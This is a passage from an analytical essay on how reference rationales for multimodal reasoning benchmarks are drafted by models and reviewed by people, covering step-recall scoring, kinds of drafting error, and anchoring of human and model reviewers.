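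Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much six models' outputs changed. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the questions, and the models tended to ignore the image on the same questions. This overlap was weaker but still present on MMVP, one of CRYSTAL's sources, where ignoring the blurred region did not consistently go with more errors. However, Zhang also shows six images from the wider study on which three models were all wrong with over 99% confidence.

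Agreement among the drafting models is even weaker evidence because every model is shown the answer. One CRYSTAL question asks how many boats are in a photograph of a residential street, and the stored answer is one. The reference states that there is no water, then identifies "a hull-shaped object on a small trailer or rack" and concludes that it is a boat. This may be right, but all four models had been told to expect exactly one boat, so their agreement would be little evidence that the object is a boat.

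Agreement between models is better evidence when it concerns a detail that the answer does not imply, such as the exact height of a bar when the question only asks which bar is taller. Two models that misread the bar independently would probably give different numbers. Disagreement is even more useful because it shows a reviewer where to look, but CRYSTAL's software can merge a reading of 45 with one of 40 and discard one before anyone sees the conflict. The software could easily show annotators how many models wrote each step and which values conflicted.

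### Do models omit steps, or are the references too long?

Because CRYSTAL keeps every cluster, its references are long, averaging 11.6 steps. GPT-5 has a step precision of 0.925 but a step recall of only 0.479. Nearly all of the 20 tested models show the same pattern, which Barrios and Jin call "cherry-picking". They think the models write a few safe steps and leave out the rest of the reasoning. The low recall could also mean that the references contain many steps that a good solution doesn't need.

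The number of steps each model writes helps distinguish these explanations. Each model step can match only one reference step, so a model that writes 4.64 steps on average can cover at most about 40% of an average reference.

| Model | Steps written | Steps written ÷ 11.6 | Step recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.73 | 0.32 | 0.347 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 3.75 | 0.32 | 0.325 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 4.64 | 0.40 | 0.416 |
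| GPT-5-mini | 7.57 | 0.65 | 0.669 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.10 | 1.47 | 0.765 |

For the first four models, recall is almost exactly the length of the response divided by the length of the reference. Recall can be slightly higher than this ratio because Barrios and Jin average it question by question. So for models that write less than the reference, recall mostly measures how much they write. Judging by its scores, GPT-5 wrote about six steps per question.

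Barrios and Jin give three replies to the objection that the references are too long. First, Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches a recall of 0.765, so high coverage is possible. That is true, but Gemini wrote almost 50% more steps than the references contain, and its precision was only 0.701. Second, commercial models, which took no part in the drafting, also have high precision and low recall. Third, models that write very few steps have precision above 0.96. Overlong references would also produce the second and third patterns, so neither counts against the objection.

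The prompts also support the second explanation. The drafting prompt gives 15 to 20 items as typical for street photographs, while tested models are told to give enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler". The references contain a lot of filler. The reference for a puzzle in which Anna follows left and right turns on a map has 12 steps, and the ten printed in the supplement all restate the question or the answer format. A chart reference includes a step to check that the total "matches the expected answer value", which a tested model can't do because it doesn't have the answer.

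Barrios and Jin illustrate cherry-picking with a geometry problem about the shaded areas of three squares. Qwen3-VL-32B calculates that each shaded area is a quarter of its square and correctly concludes that they are equal. Its recall is 0.194 because the reference has 31 steps, including proofs that triangles are congruent. The shorter calculation looks like a complete solution, so the low recall here reflects a different method.

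Further evidence comes from a training experiment in which Barrios and Jin rewarded InternVL3.5-4B for correct answers and for matching steps that the same four models had drafted for a separate training set. Its responses grew from 3.75 to 9.49 steps, and its F1 rose from 0.432 to 0.833, higher than that of any of the 20 models in the main test. Its accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.8%, still 12 points below GPT-5's. The small model improved much more at writing the kind of list that CRYSTAL rewards than at answering the questions.

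Models surely omit useful steps sometimes, and someone auditing a model's reading of a chart has good reason to want every value written down. But the recall scores can't show how often models leave out useful steps. Annotators could mark which reference steps are necessary, as MM-THEBench's reviewers did, and Barrios and Jin could then recalculate recall on those steps alone.

### A human check of the step matching

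Recall and precision also depend on the software that matches a model's steps to the reference. Barrios and Jin tested this software on 100 pairs of steps, using responses from a strong, a moderate and a weak model. One annotator judged whether the two steps in each pair meant the same thing, without seeing the software's decision. The annotator's judgment matched the software's decision on 84 pairs, with a kappa of 0.534.

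They agreed on all 47 pairs with a similarity below CRYSTAL's threshold of 0.35. Barrios and Jin present this as evidence that the software never matches unrelated steps, but it rejects every pair below the threshold by definition, so the result shows only that it missed no true matches among those 47.

All 16 disagreements were among the 53 pairs above the threshold. If the software accepted all 53, the annotator rejected 16 of them, or 30%. Barrios and Jin instead describe 9 false matches and 7 missed ones. Those counts are possible if some steps had already been paired with a closer partner, and they fit the reported kappa if the software accepted only 23 pairs. The annotator would then have rejected 9 of the 23, or 39%. The sample deliberately included many borderline pairs, so the rejection rate in normal scoring is probably lower.

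The annotator compared the steps with each other without checking them against the image, so the 84% agreement is not evidence that the reference steps, or the steps matched to them, are true. In another geometry problem, MiniCPM-v2.6-8B treats a triangle with two equal sides as necessarily equilateral, brings in an irrelevant hexagon and gives the wrong angle. Barrios and Jin call this reasoning fabricated, yet their software matched all three of its steps to the reference, for a perfect precision of 1.

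## What errors the drafts contain

A draft can contain four kinds of error: a wrong answer, format drift, missing visual grounding or a logical gap. In an invented example, a drawing shows a rectangular garden measuring 8 m by 5 m, with a 2 m gate in one of the short sides. The question is how much fencing the garden needs besides the gate. The perimeter is 2 × (8 + 5) = 26 m, so the answer is 26 − 2 = 24 m. The drafting model's instructions require one claim per step and the answer alone on the last line.

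| Error | Definition | Faulty draft | Check that catches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | The final answer differs from the correct one | "The perimeter is 26 m, so the garden needs 26 m of fencing" | Answer matching: comparing the final answer with the answer key |
| Format drift | The draft departs from the required form | The whole calculation and the answer are in one step | A form check: comparing the layout and labels with the instructions |
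| Missing visual grounding | A step describes something that the image does not show | "The gate is in one of the long sides" | Looking at the image |
| Logical gap | An inference between two steps is missing or invalid | "The two sides add up to 13 m, so the garden needs 24 m of fencing" | Following the argument |

Only the draft in the first row ends in a wrong answer. The other three give 24 m and would pass answer matching. A draft can also have several errors, since a model that misreads a side as 9 m will usually get the fencing wrong too.

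### How often drafts contain errors

VRC-Bench's correction rate of over 25% doesn't separate one kind of error from another. More detailed counts exist for other kinds of model-written text.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced ScholScan in *Not Search, but Scan* to test whether models can find errors in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro either planted an error in an accepted paper or extracted a real one from the public reviews of a rejected paper. It then wrote a question and a short explanation of the error. Two experts checked each item independently, and a third settled disagreements. The experts discarded 1,700 of the 3,500 candidates and revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800 (86%). They corrected wrong references to the evidence or logical flaws in 1,207 explanations (67% of the 1,800).

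These figures overstate how often Gemini was wrong, because the team discarded some items to balance the categories and rewrote some questions to make them harder. Some corrections to explanations were also small. One explanation described a contradiction in a paper, which includes a certain protein in a complex on page 4 but omits it on page 12. The experts kept this contradiction and deleted a more speculative third piece of evidence.

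ScholScan's explanations also differ from ordinary solution chains, because they describe a fault in a paper and cite passages that may be many pages apart. But Gemini started from a known error, much as a model starts from a known answer in answer-shown drafting, and evidently it still sometimes cited the wrong evidence.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, had people label every step in 2,866 model-written solutions to multimodal questions, most of them mathematical. (This is Weiyun Wang's group, not the one that measured errors in chart values.) The solutions came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QvQ-72B and InternVL2.5-78B. The labelled set, called VisualProcessBench, has 26,950 steps:

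| Label | Steps | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 16,585 | 62% |
| Wrong | 7,691 | 29% |
| Neutral (no reasoning or new information) | 2,674 | 10% |

The average solution has 9.4 steps, of which 2.7 are wrong. The first three steps have a lower error rate than later ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to difficulty, since problems that need more steps tend to be harder. All four models are now old, so a drafting model from late 2026 would probably have a lower error rate on the same questions.

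*EdiTikZ* (Greisinger, Zhao and Eger, 2026) reports error rates for a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model was given pairs of scientific figures, along with the code that draws them, and wrote instructions for turning one figure into the other. Two annotators checked 125 pairs and found at least one error in 50% of the instructions. The model left out a change in 34%, described a real change incorrectly in 33%, and invented a change in 10%.

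An edit instruction requires the same careful description of an image as the visual steps in a rationale, though it isn't a chain of reasoning. The annotators rated 83% of the instructions good or very good, so they must have given those ratings to many instructions that contained an error. The average instruction lists about four changes, and a mistake in any one of them counts as an error.

### Wrong answers

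A draft can reach a wrong answer because the model misinterpreted the question. In *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, Ga and Chang (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models on a 20-question earth science exam. When GPT-4o received a whole page as one image, it treated a question about a galaxy's spectrum as one about a meteorite's. The models did better with typed questions and separate pictures, but 36 of their 60 answers were still wrong.

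A model can also reason correctly and then give a wrong answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In 42 of the 132 cases where a model failed at a simple text procedure, it derived the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 failures came from the smallest models, which benchmark builders are unlikely to use for drafting.

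Answer matching catches both kinds of failure, but a mismatch can also come from a faulty question or answer key. In a later audit, Kelly's team removed 115 of its 251 groups of related questions that people could solve, for faults that included ambiguous questions and incorrect answer keys.

### Format drift

A draft with format drift may be entirely true, but its step size, labels, notation or placement of the answer will distort the scoring. If the one-step draft about the garden became the reference, a model that calculated the perimeter correctly but did not account for the gate would get no credit for the perimeter. A reference with separate steps would give the model partial recall.

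Padding is a common form of drift, and it lowers the recall of any model that skips it. One solution in VisualProcessBench opens with a plan to analyse the terms and their definitions, a step the annotators labelled neutral. At VisualProcessBench's rate, a ten-step draft would contain one neutral step on average.

Wording from the drafting prompt can also end up in the rationale. For errors about citations, ScholScan's prompt calls the citing paper P and the cited paper S, and gives each type of error a letter. One explanation in the finished benchmark still begins, "The edited P contains a Type H error". There is no reason for a tested model's answer to use these codes, and the model is not told that the paper was edited. Reviewers checking whether the explanation was true had little reason to object to the wording.

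Software can check whether a draft has the right number of steps, uses only permitted step labels and puts the answer in the right place, but it can't easily check whether a permitted step label is the correct one. For example, Greisinger and colleagues noticed that Qwen sometimes described a removal as a modification, in which a label is replaced "with nothing". The instruction would still work, and "modify" is a permitted step label, so a simple form check would accept it. To catch the error, someone has to read the step and compare it with the definition of "modify".

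### Missing visual grounding

A step lacks visual grounding if the image doesn't show what the step claims. The model may have misread something in the image, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it took the wrong value for a planet's axial tilt from a graph in the Korean exam.

The model may also ignore the image. Ga and Chang report that on an exam question with a pressure-temperature diagram, GPT-4o skipped the diagram and relied on background knowledge of how rock melts when the pressure on it falls. Such errors are especially awkward for a reviewer who knows the subject, because the model's statement may be true in general, and only the diagram can show whether it applies to the question.

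Reading values from a picture is a large part of the difficulty. When Greisinger and colleagues withheld the code behind the figures, the share of instructions with an error rose from 50% to 80%. Omissions rose by 16 percentage points, and wrong numbers rose from 1% to 8.5%. Without the code, the model had to estimate values from the image that it could otherwise have found exactly in text. Builders of chart benchmarks could give the drafting model the data behind each chart, if they have it, but photographs and scans have no such data.

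A reader can't detect a grounding error from the draft alone, because a false observation can be consistent with the rest of the text. For example, nothing else in the draft about the garden contradicts the claim that the gate is in a long side.

### Logical gaps

A logical gap occurs when a step does not follow from the steps before it, either because the draft leaves something out or because the inference is invalid. One VisualProcessBench problem is to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into two numbers with the largest possible sum. The model's plan was to put the largest digits in the tens places, which would give 52 + 43 = 95. It then correctly added 54 and 32 to get 86, but those numbers don't follow from the plan, because the 4 is in the units place. The annotators marked the plan as wrong too, although it seems sound, so human labels are also open to dispute.

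In the Korean exam, GPT-4o correctly calculated the ratio of two wavelengths as 0.5 but failed to conclude that the second was twice as long as the first. In another question, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work out from a table what the letter A stood for, but instead assumed that it was dark energy. A draft that makes such an assumption can still reach the right answer if the assumption happens to be true, but its reasoning is missing a step.

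To find a gap, a reviewer has to follow the argument and identify what supports each step. This takes subject knowledge, and the models of early 2025 were poor substitutes for a knowledgeable person. Wang and colleagues had models judge the steps in VisualProcessBench and measured how well the models recognised both correct and wrong steps. GPT-4o scored 60.3, compared with 50 for random guessing. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 for recognising correct steps but only 19.2 for wrong ones, because it approved nearly every step. Newer models may be much better at this.

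### Why an answer filter misses grounding errors

An answer filter like OMIBench's can catch a false observation only if the observation changes the answer. The misread bar in the library chart did not change the answer, and neither does the position of the gate. The filter can also miss a slightly wrong value in a multiple-choice question, because the value often leads to the same option as the correct one.

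Huang and colleagues measured hallucination rates of under 15% when the model's answer was right and over 30% when it was wrong, which gives a rough idea of how many errors would get through. The table below assumes rates of exactly 15% and 30% and a model that answers two-thirds of 300 questions correctly, which is about Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the benchmark's image questions.

| | Drafts | Drafts with a hallucination | Share |
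| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer (kept) | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Wrong answer (removed) | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All drafts | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The filter would discard a third of the drafts but reduce the share with a hallucination only from 20% to 15%.

The filter would also change which errors remain. Huang and colleagues found that hallucinations in reasoning, with or without a perception error, were more common behind wrong answers than behind right ones. Hallucinations in perception alone were less strongly linked to whether the answer was right. Drafts that pass the filter should therefore contain fewer reasoning errors, but many misreadings of images should remain.

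These rates come from models being tested, not from drafts. They may also be too low, because MM-THEBench's text-only judge may accept a false claim about a detail the reference doesn't mention.

Applying the same idea to single steps doesn't solve the problem. To label training data automatically, Wang and colleagues had a model continue each partial solution 16 times. They counted the latest step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The false statement about the gate would easily pass, because a continuation can still arrive at 24 m. The method marked about 10% of steps as wrong, whereas people marked 29% in VisualProcessBench. The two sets contain different questions and solutions from different models, so the lenient test may explain only part of the gap.

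A model can also make an error and correct it before giving the right answer. Wang and colleagues show a solution in which the model first reaches a wrong answer and then corrects it. The solution would pass an answer filter, but a reviewer would have to delete the false steps before it could serve as a reference.

### Errors of late-2026 models

Newer drafting models should produce fewer errors of every kind, but the remaining errors may be harder to catch. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

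Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to assign these causes. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work and got 72%, but people only spot-checked the labels. The share also depends on the questions, 58% of which include an image. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so 73% is not the share of visual errors to expect in a typical set of drafts. The 73% figure also excludes misreadings that did not affect the answer.

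In 40% of the cases that Kelly's team examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such an error would be easy to overlook in a draft. A reviewer who reads that a photograph contains eleven keys will probably notice if there are only three, but has to count them to find that there are twelve.

Other recent tests also suggest that vision is the main weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to visual perception, 41% to inferences about what an image implies, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. A draft that misses such a cue may contain no false statement about the image, so a reviewer would have to look for what it leaves out as well as check each claim.

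Counting is particularly difficult for models. For 62% of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed on all three attempts, compared with 16% of questions overall. These figures predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra to the test. If a reference rationale depends on a count, a person should therefore count the objects even when several drafting models agree.

Giving the drafting model more time to reason should remove many more calculation errors and logical gaps than misreadings of images. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four related questions correctly on each of four tries. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

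Drafting each rationale several times would help with some of the remaining errors. On average, about half of the models' shortfall on this measure came from questions they sometimes got right, and half from questions they got wrong on all six attempts. Comparing the drafts could expose answers that vary, even without an answer key, but would be less useful for questions the models get wrong every time.

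## What reviewers miss when they start from a draft

Reviewers can miss an error because they are in a hurry or don't know the subject well enough. They can also miss one because the draft has influenced their judgement, which psychologists call anchoring. In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. People guessed about 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and about 45% when it had stopped at 65.

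In an invented item, a photograph shows a pressure gauge with its needle at 3.4 bar, and the draft gives the reading as 3.6.

| Cause | How the reviewer misses the error | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haste | Approves the step without looking at the gauge | More time for each item |
| Lack of expertise | Looks, but doesn't know that each small mark stands for 0.2 bar | Training or a different reviewer |
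| Anchoring | Looks and can read the scale, but accepts 3.6 because the needle seems close enough | A reading taken before seeing the draft |

A draft is a far better guide than a random number from a wheel of fortune, so following it is often sensible. Anchoring does harm when reviewers accept a wrong step that they would have got right on their own. Researchers can test for this by giving the same task to two similar groups, one with a draft and one without.

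### Correcting a parser's output

Berzak, Huang and colleagues ran such a test on grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). A parser is a program that labels each word's part of speech and links the word to the one it depends on. In one of the paper's examples, the parser labels "help" in the phrase "you need help" as a verb, and the reviewer changes it to a noun, the object of "need".

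The annotators were five MIT students who had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating similar sentences. For each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, one student annotated from scratch and a second reviewed the result. A third student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. None of the reviewers knew where the annotations came from. Each sentence then had three references, and the researchers scored both parsers against each one. The table gives the percentage of words for which the parser got both the link and its label right.

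| Reference | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotated from scratch | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers score about equally against the reference made from scratch, but each scores clearly higher than the other when the reference was corrected from its own output. The formula used for ONLINE-B gives a drafting advantage of (89.16 − 84.86) − (82.29 − 82.05), or about 4.1 points, for Turbo and 3.7 points for RBG. Each parser also scores more than two points higher against the reference corrected from the other's output than against the one made from scratch, probably because the two parsers share some tendencies that people don't.

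The fifth student then compared the references wherever they differed, again without knowing their sources. The student preferred the from-scratch version to the corrected Turbo version in 64% of the 444 cases where the two disagreed about which word another word depends on. This preference is clear, but the difference in overall quality is small, equal to a net gain on about 2% of all the words.

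Haste and inexperience are unlikely to explain much of this. The students knew the task well, and the form made them act on every word, either by typing a correction or by deleting a # sign to approve it, though a reviewer could still delete a sign without thinking. But two people worked on each from-scratch annotation and only one on each corrected parse, so some of the difference in quality may come from the extra person.

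For benchmark builders, the most useful result is that the judge often preferred the from-scratch version to links that reviewers had approved. Where the two disagreed, the judge chose the from-scratch version about 78% of the time if only one parser had proposed the link, and 58% if both had. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. They did not test this plan, and agreement between multimodal models may be a less reliable sign of correctness because they share so many errors.

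### Suggestions from language models

Suggestions from language models influence people in a similar way. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview alone and on another with GPT-4's suggestions. The experts' agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them.

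The experts also read more than twice as fast with suggestions, so haste could partly explain their higher agreement with GPT-4, but the individual results suggest it isn't the only reason. One expert sped up only from 110 to 130 words per minute, but agreement rose from 50% to 69%. Another went from 87 to 330 words per minute, while agreement rose only from 60% to 62%. These figures come from single interviews, and each expert's two interviews were different.

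An earlier stage of the same study is closer to reviewing a rationale, because the experts had to write a list of topics instead of choosing from one. Two experts worked alone and listed 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and ended with a joint list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and rarely added new ones. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly although it took up little of the interviews. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were two people on each side and each person had a different interview, but it is what one would expect if people who start from a draft tidy its contents well and overlook what it omits.

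Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers labelled quotations from community conversations, mostly about the pandemic in New York, with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. These majorities chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when workers couldn't see the proposals, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase.

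The workers were no faster with suggestions. They took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often in every condition. So the suggestions strongly influenced even people who took their time and understood the basic task.

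GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers used the assisted labels as the reference instead of the unaided ones, even though GPT-4's own labels stayed the same. The assisted workers also felt more confident, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the reference is sound.

Neither of these studies had an answer key, because people can reasonably disagree about themes and topics. The studies show that suggestions change people's judgements a great deal, but not that the judgements became worse.

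### When starting from a suggestion helps

Some experiments found that suggestions improve the result. Berzak and colleagues describe a 1993 study for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English, in which correcting automatic part-of-speech labels was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better, more consistent results. Two annotators agreed on 92.8% of the labels when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected the same automatic output.

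The higher agreement is weak evidence of quality. Two people who start from the same draft will agree wherever both leave it alone, including where it is wrong. The 1993 study also measured quality directly by comparing the work with a separate annotation, which is stronger evidence. But its annotators were at the start of their project and had little practice. Berzak's team used more experienced people and had a second person review the from-scratch work, which removed many of the slips that had made from-scratch annotation look worse.

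Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, had 21 students decide whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. Seven students worked unaided, and the others saw suggestions from a small language model. Those who saw suggestions accepted only about 70% of them, and this share did not rise as they got used to the model. The researchers excluded one student who had rushed, accepting nearly every suggestion at less than a second per tweet. On 60 tweets that experts had already labelled, the unaided students were right 71% of the time, while a group that saw suggestions from a fixed model was right 91% of the time.

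However, the suggestions on those 60 tweets were 97% correct, almost certainly because the model had trained on the same expert labels. On tweets it had not trained on, the model was right only 68% of the time. A simple formula shows why this matters:

Accuracy with suggestions = *f* × accuracy of the suggestions + (1 − *f*) × accuracy unaided

Here *f* is the share of items on which a person just follows the suggestion. The students' 91% implies an *f* of about 0.77. If they followed suggestions equally often on new tweets, their accuracy there would be 0.77 × 68% + 0.23 × 71%, or about 69%, slightly below what they achieved alone. This estimate is probably too low, because people reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones when the mistake is obvious. For example, one tweet reported that Naomi Campbell was taking protective measures on a trip. The model treated it as a comment on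 government policy, presumably because of the word "measures", an error people can easily spot.

The formula also helps reconcile the other results. Following a draft improves a person's work if the draft is more accurate than they are, and harms it if the draft is less accurate. Berzak's trained students had little to learn from a parser that got 82% of the words right, whereas an automatic tagger may well have been more accurate than the beginners of 1993.

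In reference rationales, whether the drafting model or its reviewers are more reliable depends on the type of step. A strong model may calculate more reliably than its reviewers, so trusting its arithmetic would do little harm. People are often better at reading images, and vision was the main weakness of late-2026 models in the tests. Anchoring is therefore likely to do the most harm in steps that describe a picture.

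### Would a chain of steps anchor people more?

A limited search found no experiment that directly tested whether rationales or worked solutions anchor reviewers. The existing evidence concerns labels, parses and lists of topics. There are reasons to expect a chain of steps to anchor people less than these do, and reasons to expect it to anchor them more.

A reasoning chain gives a careful reader more chances to notice an error than a single label does. If the draft gives the gauge reading as 3.6 bar and later subtracts 3 to get 0.4, the inconsistency gives the reviewer a reason to check the photograph. Many steps also have a definite right answer, unlike the themes in Schroeder's experiment, so a reviewer who checks can tell whether a step is correct.

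A fluent chain of reasoning supplies reasons as well as a conclusion. Each step makes the next one seem natural, and a correct final answer makes the whole chain look sound. An annotator who doubts a part-of-speech label can consider the other labels, but a reviewer reading a rationale has no such list of missing steps or other ways to solve the problem. The experts who started from GPT-4's topics faced the same difficulty and added very little.

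Among longer texts, translation is the closest comparison, and its results are more encouraging. In the study by Liu and colleagues, corrected machine translations were among the best of 11 kinds of translation. But a translator can compare the draft with the complete source sentence, phrase by phrase. Omissions are harder to notice when the source is a picture, because it has no such order to follow.

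With few changes, Berzak's design would work for rationales. For each question, one person could write the steps from scratch and another could correct a draft. A second reviewer would check both versions so that neither gets more attention. A judge who doesn't know which version is which would then use the image to check every claim on which the two differ.

### Judging before seeing the draft

The most direct countermeasure is to show reviewers the draft only after they have made their own judgement. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, did this at the language-learning company Duolingo, citing the experiments by Choi and Schroeder as the reason. Their dataset covers 11 languages and records what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, such as age or diet. One trained annotator for each language labelled the sentences before anyone considered the models' labels. A senior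 expert then examined some cases where the annotator and a model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

Under this last rule, the person's version stands unless the model's disagreement leads the expert to clear evidence of a mistake. In ordinary draft correction, the model's version is the default and is changed only if a person objects.

The models still had some influence. GPT-4o helped the team summarise patterns in earlier labels, which experts then turned into guidelines, and model predictions determined which sentences the annotators saw. If GPT-4o applied an unusual standard for what counts as "serious", every annotator could have picked it up from the guidelines. Gao and colleagues describe their procedure as a way to reduce anchoring, but they don't compare it with one in which annotators see the model's labels first.

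If reviewers had to write a complete rationale before opening the draft, most of the labour it saves would be lost. It would be quicker for them to write down only what they see before opening it, such as the reading on the gauge, the number of bicycles or the heights of the relevant bars. Software could then highlight any value that differs from the draft. This would guard against anchoring in the steps where it is likely to do the most harm. It would not help with logical gaps, and a reviewer could become attached to a hasty first reading and reject a correct draft.

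Schroeder and colleagues also suggest showing people several alternatives, or the model's confidence, instead of a single set of suggestions. CRYSTAL could do this with its four drafts.

### OmniEarth-Bench's 20% rule

Fengxiang Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the two Wang groups mentioned earlier, tried to secure independence with a numerical limit in *OmniEarth-Bench*. The benchmark tests models on satellite images and other observations of the Earth, and 610 of its questions have reference rationales. A typical task is to find one damaged building in pictures taken before and after a disaster.

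GPT-4o writes a chain of reasoning from the question and the correct answer. An annotator with at least a bachelor's degree then writes a new set of key steps, using GPT-4o's chain only for reference. The two versions must overlap by less than 20% in meaning and logic. PhD students in relevant fields check the annotator's steps for sound logic, scientific accuracy and completeness, and the team then shortens them.

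The rule prevents annotators from approving a draft they haven't read, and it should stop them from copying GPT-4o's phrasing. But it doesn't make their work independent of the draft. They have to read GPT-4o's chain to avoid it, so the draft still strongly influences them, by steering them away from what it says.

The conflict is sharpest when GPT-4o is right. Suppose the question about the gauge is whether the pressure exceeds a limit of 3 bar. A good draft has three steps: the needle is at 3.4, the limit is 3, and 3.4 is higher. Two people working independently would write nearly the same thing. Under the 20% rule, the annotator would have to leave out a necessary fact, add unnecessary ones or find an odd route to the answer. OmniEarth-Bench's rationales average 5.8 steps, so if the team counted whole steps, an annotator could typically share at most one with GPT-4o. The paper's description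 of the rule doesn't cover how the team measured overlap, and a looser measure would make the problem smaller.

The test results are consistent with references that differ needlessly from ordinary solutions. The four models tested on these questions had a step precision of 90% to 95% but a step recall of only 23% to 36%. The low recall could also have other causes, since the questions are hard and the models may have written too little. A fair check would be to have new experts solve some questions without seeing a draft, then score their steps against the references. If the experts also had low recall, the references would be too unusual to serve as a standard.

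The rule may still be a reasonable way to stop GPT-4o from gaining an advantage on the test, but it could easily overcorrect and put it at a disadvantage. It would be better for the annotator to write first and then compare the result with the model's draft. High overlap would then be mild evidence that both versions are right, and a contradiction would show where someone needs to look at the image again.

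### Model reviewers anchor too

Model reviewers can also miss more errors when they see an earlier answer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 re-examine 222 messages that an older model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.62%) when it saw no earlier label, but only 25 (11.26%) when the prompt included the older model's wrong label and a note that this was a repeat attempt. The note alone made no real difference.

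The researchers also attached wrong labels to 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without one.

An instruction to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on these 219 messages, but it did not work in a separate test in which GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5 after seeing a low earlier score. Telling the model to reason step by step increased the drop in that summary's score from 0.43 to 0.63 points. So builders who use a model as a checker would do better to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt than to rely on a warning.

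An automated check like M3CoTBench's can only partly keep the draft from influencing the reviewer, because the checking model has to see the step it is checking. The prompt can at least leave out that a student or another model has already approved the step. Asking the model to read the image before it sees the step would make the check more independent, but wouldn't help if the model misreads the image the same way every time, as the models in Jin's medical study usually did.

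A model's earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that assessed many reviewers' comments on a scientific paper in a single conversation. On one paper, several reviewers raised a similar concern about replication in single-cell data. The model rated it significant each time, with almost the same reasoning, while experts consistently rated it only marginally significant. A checker that reads a whole rationale in one session could likewise carry an early misjudgement through the later steps. Builders can avoid this for visual grounding by checking each claim about the image in a new session. Logical gaps are harder to check this way, because the checker needs the earlier steps to judge whether the next one follows.

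## How much human review is enough

Some reference rationales will still contain errors after people have corrected the drafts. None of the benchmarks discussed so far reports the share that do, known as the residual error rate. The closest substitute is the correction rate, the share of drafts that reviewers changed. Thawakar and colleagues put it at over 25% for VRC-Bench.

### Why a correction rate does not measure quality

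A high correction rate can mean that the drafts were poor or that the reviewers were careful. Let *d* be the share of drafts with a flaw, and *c* the detection rate, the share of flawed drafts that reviewers recognise and repair. If reviewers make no needless or harmful changes, then:

Correction rate = *d* × *c*

Residual error rate = *d* × (1 − *c*)

The same correction rate is therefore compatible with very different references:

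| Correction rate | Detection rate | Drafts flawed at the start | References still flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 80% | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| 25% | 60% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 80% | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% | 20% |

A benchmark whose reviewers changed 5% of the drafts could be much cleaner than one whose reviewers changed 25%, or much worse.

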